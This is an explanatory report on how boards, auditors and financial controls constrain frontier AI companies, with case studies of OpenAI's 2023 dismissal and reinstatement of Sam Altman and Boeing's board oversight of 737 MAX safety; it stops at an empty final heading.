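# How boards, audit functions and financial controls constrain frontier AI developers

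## How a board, an auditor or a budget can stop a company

Corporate governance is how a company's owners and directors steer it and check the people who run it day to day. In a large company, this involves a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and is legally responsible for overseeing the company. It also involves auditors, who test records and procedures, and internal controls, such as a required second signature on a payment, which prevent or detect error, fraud or unauthorised action. Corporate governance matters for frontier AI developers (or AI labs), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they largely decide for themselves what to train, when to release it and how much to spend.

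### What a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's business or directs those who do. Its decisions include the long-term business plan and the hiring and firing of executive officers, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the statute. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present can make a decision, so on a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive.

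A board can also demand reports and refuse a large contract. It normally leaves product design, pricing, most hiring and the daily running of projects to management, because most directors are part-time and meet only a few times a year. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although Delaware expects them to read those reports critically. Under the business judgment rule, courts also decline to second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The rule applies equally to decisions to halt a product and decisions to release one.

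Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. In a controlled company, a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes, that holder or group can do this alone. Stock exchanges also exempt controlled companies from some of their rules on board independence. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the directors can vote to dismiss that person, who can then remove them from the board.

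### Who may commit how much money

No board can review every purchase, so companies adopt a delegation of authority, a set of rules on who may commit how much money and above what sum the board must approve. Federal regulations treat such rules as part of a listed company's financial controls. *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines these controls as including reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised.

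A hypothetical AI lab has three approval levels. The head of infrastructure may commit up to $10 million and the chief financial officer up to $200 million. Anything larger needs a board vote. A research team requests a computing cluster for four years at $150 million a year. The supplier insists on a take-or-pay contract, under which the lab pays whether or not it uses the machines.

The request goes first to the head of infrastructure, who checks whether the team needs that many chips and whether the lab already has some idle. The head of infrastructure can reject the request but cannot approve it. The chief financial officer then reviews the price, the cancellation terms and the cash available. One year's payment is within the officer's limit, but the full commitment of $600 million is three times that limit, so the request goes to the board. The board can approve the contract, reject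 it, shorten it, or attach a condition, such as keeping half of the cluster switched off until the first model trained on the cluster has passed its safety tests. Once the lab has signed, one employee places the order, another confirms delivery and a third pays the invoice. Accountants call this segregation of duties, and it means that a false payment needs more than one dishonest person.

If the approval limits apply to payments per year, or if the team splits the order into four one-year contracts, the chief financial officer can sign alone and the board may read about it afterwards. A request that reaches the directors late is also harder to refuse, because the supplier may have already reserved the chips and the researchers may have built next year's plans on them.

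A risk limit is similar, but it caps a measured risk or exposure, and the unit taking the risk may exceed it only with approval from outside the unit. Banks set such limits on possible trading losses. AI developers' safety frameworks are comparable. They are published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides.

### Auditors and the three lines

Limits of either kind depend on people checking that they are followed. Companies usually divide this work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line consists of the staff who make and sell the product and manage the risks of doing so. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board as well as to management.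 In the invented lab, the research team and the head of infrastructure are in the first line. A risk officer who reviews the cluster's security before the lab signs is in the second. Months later, the internal auditors check a sample of contracts for the right signatures.

Internal audit gets its independence from its tie to the board. Under the Three Lines Model, the board is responsible for hiring and firing the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the audit chief without managers in the room. To stay independent, internal auditors may not make management's decisions, so they can report that a product release broke the company's rules but cannot block it. The second line is closer to the decision and may have the power to block a release, but it is "never fully independent from management", in the IIA's words. The institute issued a new version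 of the model in July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) found the core structure unchanged.

The three lines of defense model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed ways for AI companies to adopt the model and reviewed research on its effects. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone, and some of it is weak. For example, in a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Critics of the model argue that second-line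 staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The second criticism applies especially to AI labs, where the people who best understand a new AI model are usually the people building it.

The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee financial reporting, the outside auditor and usually internal audit. For companies listed on US exchanges, the eCFR's *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, sets the committee's terms. Members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The committee, rather than management, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. This gives the committee information that has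 not passed through the chief executive and the money to get more of it, both of which directors often lack.

The external auditor is an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. At larger listed companies, it also gives an opinion on the controls behind them, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on those controls. A material weakness is a control flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement in the accounts could go undetected. The securities regulators' definition, reproduced in Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, requires only a "reasonable possibility" of this, so no misstatement needs to have occurred. If managers restrict the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. None of this forbids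 the company to do anything, and an adverse opinion stops a company only if the lenders and investors who read it react.

### Investors' money and other people's safety

Financial controls are meant to protect a company's investors. The federal definition covers accurate records, authorised spending and the safety of the company's assets. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors need not test a control if its failure could not materially misstate the accounts, and a lab's test of whether a model helps people build weapons usually falls into that category. Every listed company's audit committee must set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, but the rule does not entitle an engineer to use it to raise concerns that a model is unsafe.

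In the invented example, the $600 million contract for the cluster can pass all three approval levels, appear correctly in the accounts and satisfy the auditor, and the lab can then train a dangerous model on the cluster without any financial control having failed. Releasing the finished model may cost too little to require board approval under any spending limit.

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), the most widely used guide to internal control, was written by a group of accounting and auditing associations and covers operations and legal compliance as well as reporting. But it defines risk as the possibility that an event will hurt the company's ability to achieve its objectives. Harm to outsiders counts if the directors have made avoiding it an objective, if the law forbids it, or if it would cost the company money. Schuett, who is concerned with harm to society,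 points out that private and public interests sometimes coincide, since a company that prevents accidents also avoids lawsuits. These interests differ when the victims cannot sue, or when the damage would be larger than the company could ever pay for.

Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty. They must set up a system for reporting the company's central risks and respond to the warnings it produces. Directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Boeing's shareholders, for example, sued its directors because the board had received no regular safety reports.

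A company can also organize as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives people outside the company no way to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people affected, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

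Most boards also lack a committee devoted mainly to risk. *Oversight in the AI Era*, a memorandum by Parker, Berlin and Brown of the accounting firm PwC, reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies have a board-level risk committee, mostly in financial services. At other companies, risk is overseen by the full board or by an audit committee that is already responsible for the accounts.

### What fast growth does to controls

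Controls are designed for a company as it is at the time, and they can stop working as the company changes. COSO asks managers to consider whether changes in their business could make controls ineffective, and auditors who report on financial controls must warn readers that those controls may become inadequate as conditions change. If a company's spending grows by 10% a year, it is about 2% higher at each quarterly board meeting than at the one before. If spending grows tenfold in a year, it is 78% higher, so directors who approve a budget in January are overseeing a substantially different company by April.

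Growth also weakens approval limits, though less obviously. Suppose the invented lab grows tenfold and keeps its $200 million limit. Routine orders now need a board vote, the agenda fills up, and the directors raise the limit to $2 billion to clear it. The chief financial officer can then sign a $600 million contract alone, though it would have needed the whole board's approval a year earlier. If the directors had kept the old limit, they would have had only a few minutes to consider each contract, which is not obviously better.

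Staff and systems also lag behind. A lab can sign a contract in a week but may need months to recruit auditors who understand computing contracts or to install a purchasing system that detects split orders. In a small finance team, one person may have to both place orders and pay for them, in which case COSO leaves managers to devise another control. The law also gives newly listed companies extra time. Managers need not assess financial controls under the federal rule until after the company's first annual report, and some audit committee members have up to a year to meet the independence test. A company that lists during a boom may therefore face the lightest requirements while it is growing fastest.

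Once a board knows it has something to decide, it can act within a day rather than wait for its next scheduled meeting. Delaware directors can meet by telephone at any time, and can act in writing without a meeting if they all consent.

### Five questions for every case

Whether a check can stop or slow a company when it matters depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the overseer learn of the problem in time? For the computing contract, "in time" means before anyone signs. Directors depend heavily on what managers send them, so a second source of information, such as internal audit, is worth a lot here.
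2. May it act? Internal auditors may report, and an external auditor may withhold a clean opinion. A board may block the contract or dismiss the chief executive. An adviser with excellent information and no authority can only try to persuade.
3. Is it independent of those it checks? Legal tests of independence look mainly at fees and formal ties. Careers, friendships and shareholdings can matter just as much, and a risk officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to keep quiet.
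4. Can it bear the cost of acting? A board with every legal power to stop a project may still face employees who would resign, investors who would pull out, or a bill of $150 million a year for idle machines.
5. Who can enforce the rule if it is ignored? A stock exchange must refuse to list a company that persistently lacks a proper audit committee, and shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duty of oversight. If a lab breaks a safety framework that it wrote for itself, there may be nobody, unless a statute or a contract gives someone outside the company the right to insist.

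## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the strongest measure a board has and dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Tuesday night, four days later, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were giving up their seats. A law firm hired by OpenAI later confirmed that the board had acted within its powers.

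### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could pay investors a capped return, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could remove its directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. In that case, tried in 2026, Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers paid, added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Microsoft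 had invested $13 billion and had no seat on the board. It had an effective veto over mergers, dissolution and changes of structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. GeekWire describes no such veto over the choice of chief executive.

The board had six members that November, and four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Altman himself, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, held three of the seats. The other three belonged to independent directors Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam"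 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). His testimony implies that a board with the same legal powers but more directors friendly to Altman would not have held the vote.

### What the directors did not know

The board's only public reason for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, but witnesses at the trial gave several.

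Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to court documents reported by GeekWire. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk, testified that the entire board had objected, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial log for The Verge.

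Another complaint concerned OpenAI's startup fund, in which Altman had an ownership stake. He testified that he had held the stake temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's warning signs. McCauley told the court that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman said. Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

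Much of the board's evidence came from two of Altman's subordinates. After Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear.

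Sutskever's deposition transcript also shows that he had done little to check the memo's claims. The memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through an internal safety review. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute or to other people the memo named as witnesses, and explained, "It didn't occur to me". He recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them.

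The charge could still be true. Murati herself testified that Altman had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and Toner and McCauley had first-hand experience of the ChatGPT launch. But the board would have found its case hard to publish, because the details were second-hand and would have exposed the people who had supplied them.

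### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Altman testified that the directors would not go into their reasons. He also testified that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a handful of others.

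On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend the directors also held a call with OpenAI's rival Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that the other directors were far more supportive and that practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. In a statement quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had arranged the call and that the other directors had favoured a merger.

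By Sunday the board was losing the support of Murati, its interim chief executive. Text messages between her and Altman indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by their decision to dismiss Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

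An open letter to the board circulated on Monday, with Murati as its first signatory. Sutskever also signed. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press (2023) saw an earlier copy listing a majority of staff but could not confirm that every signature was genuine. On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return as chief executive, without a seat on the board.

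### Why a valid decision did not hold

The directors never gave the staff a reason for the dismissal that outweighed the prospect of losing the company. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, since her complaints had helped cause the dismissal, but Murati did not tell her team about her part in it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella testified he could not get specifics from the directors either.

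The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports that autumn. A collapse would have ended the sale and left their shares close to worthless. An employee who believed the board's account of Altman could still have wanted him back for that reason.

The letter's signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", which by itself committed none of them to leaving (the text is reproduced in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Resigning from a company normally means giving up unvested shares, the part of an employee's equity that depends on staying. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss. Microsoft had assured the signatories that there were jobs for everyone, and Nadella later confirmed that it had estimated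 the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, or over $30 million per employee, including matching their pay and unvested equity. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion and notes that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman more leverage. If the staff left, the nonprofit would still control a company, but its researchers would be working under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied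 that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled the exchange and said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these circumstances were different. After he signed the employees' letter, three directors were still holding out against Altman's return.

The same pressure shaped the new board. On Tuesday Altman texted Nadella and two other Microsoft executives to ask which candidates they could accept. Nadella acknowledged in testimony that he had objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, GeekWire reported. He also said that the board could have ignored him, and Bret Taylor, who became chair, pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined with Taylor. In return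 for resigning, the outgoing directors kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for the time being, and secured an investigation into the dismissal.

### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw that investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

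According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted hurriedly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on the board.

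The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board with discretion to dismiss a chief executive can do so even when his conduct does not compel it to. The summary leaves open whether dismissal was a reasonable choice. The committee that commissioned and summarised the review also consisted of two directors whose appointments Altman had helped negotiate, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

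The trial testimony qualifies the finding on safety but does not overturn it. The directors complained that Altman had misled them or kept them uninformed, and several of their examples involved safety procedures or a product release. They did not claim that a particular model was dangerous, but that distinction matters little in practice for a board that relies on its chief executive for information about safety.

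### Too little power, or too little preparation

One reading is that the board never had real power over the chief executive. It controlled the legal entity, but the staff had the knowledge that made it valuable, and Microsoft could pay them to move. The strongest support for this reading in the testimony is the behaviour of Murati and Sutskever. They had supplied most of the written case against Altman, so a fuller explanation from the board could not have told them much, yet both signed the letter within four days. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

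On the other reading, the board had enough power and wasted it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors appointed Murati interim chief executive without securing her support, had no permanent successor ready and gave their largest investor no useful notice. Nadella called all this "amateur city". Murati said she objected to a process that "could not be trusted" as well as to its consequences.

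The directors could not have spent weeks consulting staff or Microsoft without Altman finding out, and Sutskever feared what would happen if he did. But they could still have asked a law firm to test the memo's claims, written a detailed statement to release on the Friday, and obtained Murati's commitment in writing before they signed anything. These steps would have involved few people and taken perhaps another week or two.

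Better evidence could help show which reading is right. Staff messages from before Microsoft's public offer on Sunday night would show how many people intended to leave without a guaranteed job. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, which suggests that the offer strengthened an existing threat. WilmerHale's full report would show whether the board had a case that could have persuaded anyone. The best test would be if another AI developer's board dismissed a popular chief executive with published reasons, a committed successor and a forewarned investor. If the staff still threatened to leave together and the board gave way, that would show that poor preparation was not the main problem at OpenAI. On the present evidence, the board clearly prepared badly, but a well-prepared board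 would have had to overcome the same $25 billion offer.

### The five questions

The board learned of problems too late. It heard about ChatGPT after its release, and about Altman's alleged conduct towards his executives only when two of them chose to talk. OpenAI had no anonymous hotline for staff until after the WilmerHale review, when it also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees.

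The board clearly had the authority to act, but its members were not equally independent. Sutskever had a job and equity at OpenAI, while the other three directors had neither. OpenAI's chief executive and its largest investor screened the candidates for the replacement board before it took office. Anthropic has tried to avoid this weakness by giving a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

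The board could not withstand the consequences of dismissing the chief executive. The independent directors had no shares to lose, which freed them to vote against the investors' interests but gave the staff no reason to stay. A smaller intervention, such as halting a model's release, might be less disruptive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has had explicit authority to do this since October 2025.

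Nobody outside the board had a duty to uphold its decision. A court could have confirmed that Altman was no longer chief executive, but it could not have ordered 747 people to keep working for his successor. A court did hear the evidence in 2026, but it was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, not whether the dismissal was proper. The jury found for Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

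## Boeing: a board that received no regular safety reports

The directors of Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, had no regular way of hearing about safety when two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors and Boeing rebuilt its oversight of safety, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another new 737 MAX in flight. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, ruled on the board's conduct both before and after it had a safety committee, so there is a detailed record of what the directors received in each period.

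### Before and after the first crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. On both planes, a program called MCAS forced the nose down. MCAS was supposed to correct the 737 MAX's tendency to pitch up, but it depended on a single sensor, and Boeing had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. Zurn set out these facts in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

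In September 2021 Zurn ruled that the shareholders' case against the directors could go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the shareholders' allegations as true unless the company's documents contradict them. Zurn therefore accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but did not regularly discuss safety, and the full board had no regular safety item on its agenda. Managers told the directors about safety when they chose to, and mostly reported good news. Employees could complain internally, but Boeing had no channel for passing their complaints to the board.

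The directors were also slow to react to the first crash. They first held a call about it on 23 November, 25 days after the crash, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they postponed an internal investigation while regulators carried out theirs. The second aircraft crashed the following month, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the fleet three days later.

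In the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that Zurn had seen only a "partial record" and said they were confident about what the full record would show. The case settled before their claim could be tested at trial.

### What shareholders must prove

In suits of this kind, called derivative suits, shareholders sue in the company's name, and any money they win goes to the company. The duty of oversight comes from one such suit, *Caremark*, decided in 1996. Caremark International, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court approved a settlement that gave shareholders very little, but it held that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists.

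Later rulings established that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports. Both require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Courts presume that directors act in good faith, so lawyers often call this the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

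A company's legal claims normally belong to its board, so before shareholders can reach a trial, they must also show, with specific facts, that a majority of the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. Before filing, they can demand some of the company's records. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents this way, which few investors could afford to do.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, made bad faith easier to show in some cases by letting shareholders use the lack of any board-level oversight system as evidence of the directors' state of mind. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company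 argued that it had followed food regulations. The court said this did not show that the directors had tried to oversee the company's most important risk, and it allowed the case to proceed.

Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing. In *Boeing*, a law firm's commentary, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) describe her ruling as one of several in which Delaware judges found, after product-safety disasters, that independent directors might be personally liable.

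### What the settlement required

Zurn approved a settlement in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, the largest recovery from a Caremark claim in Delaware. The shareholders' lawyers sought $18.26 million of it in fees. The directors paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. In 2020 Boeing had estimated its losses from the crashes at more than $22.5 billion, so the payment covered about 1% of them.

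One shareholder, Walter Ryan, objected that the directors should contribute something to the settlement. His lawyer said that Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, had left with $62 million. Zurn answered that no court had found the directors liable, and that a win at trial would not have produced the settlement's governance reforms.

The shareholders' lead lawyer, Joel Friedlander, also doubted that he could have won everything he had claimed. He told the Delaware Court of Chancery that it would have been "very difficult" to prove that bad faith had kept the directors from setting up a safety system in time to prevent the first crash. He thought he had a stronger case about the four months between the crashes, when the directors could have pressed to ground the fleet, but the damages for that period would have been much smaller. He also expected the board to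 give the case to a special litigation committee, a group of directors who could take control of the suit and settle it for less.

Boeing had already created a board-level Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The settlement limited its membership to independent directors and required at least three members of the board to have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee had to receive regular reports covering employees' complaints and important communications with the FAA. The chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the full board at least twice a year. Boeing also had to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate and consider safety when setting executives' pay.

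The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees, whose managers may pressure them. The settlement created an ombudsperson with whom these employees could raise concerns confidentially. Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson for five years and the other reforms for at least four. If the four years ran from the court's approval, Boeing has been free to drop most of the reforms since early 2026.

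### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To replace them, workers had to remove four bolts and open the door plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing these plugs. The workers replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back, made no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection. Any one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, and investigators never found out who had closed the plug, according to Michigan Public (2025).

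The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers "adequate training, guidance and oversight". The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also reports a "repetitive and systemic" failure to follow the procedure for removing parts. The FAA knew about this failure and had not made Boeing correct it.

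### What the safety committee knew

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes the Aerospace Safety Committee as a group of independent directors with experience in engineering, manufacturing or aviation. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at each of its own meetings. Boeing's reporting rules required that directors be told of a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

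Managers told the directors that the factory workforce was new and inexperienced after pandemic layoffs, that the supplier Spirit AeroSystems was delivering flawed fuselages, and that Boeing was having to redo a growing share of its work. They also reported that employees were wrongly certifying some manufacturing steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, this problem had held steady since 2021, and the company's remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The board did sometimes act. In October 2023, for example, it authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit.

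The directors seem to have heard much less about missing records of removed parts, the weakness behind the blowout. Managers told them that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and opened formal compliance actions. But the shareholders who sued over the blowout could not point to anything showing that the directors knew what those actions were about.

Several of the committee's regular reports came from Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted in Airways' *NTSB: Boeing to Blame for Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, that this system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not proactively find and reduce risks. The committee was therefore getting frequent reports from a process that missed important problems. In December 2023, a month before the blowout, the committee learned that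 employees had submitted fewer safety concerns than in the previous year. The factories might have improved, or employees might have become less willing to raise concerns.

### Why the second lawsuit failed

Three public pension funds sued over the blowout, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn dismissed their case in August 2026. She found that many of the reports concerned business risks, such as hiring and supply problems, where courts defer to directors' judgment. Others concerned tools or debris, which the shareholders had not connected to the missing bolts. Managers had presented the false certifications as a problem they were already working on. She called such reports "yellow flags" and held that none made the need for action so clear that ignoring it would be bad faith.

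Zurn had a good reason to set a high bar for liability. If every report of a problem could later make directors liable, they would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. But together, the two rulings mean that the duty of oversight mostly requires boards to have a reporting system. A board that regularly receives reports of a problem and assurances that managers are dealing with it is probably safe from liability, even if the problem does not improve for three years.

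Directors of AI developers may be even harder to hold liable. Aviation has detailed safety law, and Delaware judges treat breaking the law much more severely than taking a business risk. If a developer's safety framework is voluntary, its directors can argue that departing from it was a business decision. That argument is weaker where a statute requires the developer to follow its framework.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements about a company's safety oversight. A federal court in Virginia has allowed such claims about Boeing to proceed. In these suits a company is liable for misdescribing its controls, so a company with weak controls can avoid them by promising less.

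### The regulator's cap on production

After the blowout, the safety committee acted much faster than the board had in 2018. It met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members inspected the Renton factory on 18 January. The FAA had already grounded 171 aircraft. On 24 January it stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and in effect capped output at 38 aircraft a month, the rate Boeing had once planned to reach by mid-2023.

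An FAA audit then found 97 alleged breaches of its requirements at Boeing and Spirit. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to correct them and refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied. It raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines.

Boeing had slowed production voluntarily before. In December 2022 managers rated staffing, quality and supply as risks to the 737 schedule and delayed their targets by several months. But Boeing also decided when to speed up again, and in April 2023 managers told the board that the planned increase was "proceeding with manageable risk". Under the cap, Boeing had to persuade an outside body that it was ready to speed up, and it could not make up for lost revenue by building more of the same aircraft. The safety committee had not imposed such limits on management. US banking regulators put similar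 pressure on Wells Fargo when they capped the bank's assets.

The cap's effect on the safety of Boeing's aircraft is harder to judge. The company spent much of the following year building fewer than 38 a month, partly because of a strike, so the cap was not always what limited production. The audit, a criminal case and Boeing's agreement to buy Spirit all created pressure at the same time. By June 2025 the NTSB saw better training and processes at both Boeing and the FAA, but thought both still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025). The FAA had taken numerous formal and informal actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts, according to a plea agreement that Zurn quoted, but these had not fixed the problem by the time of the accident.

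### What a safety committee needs

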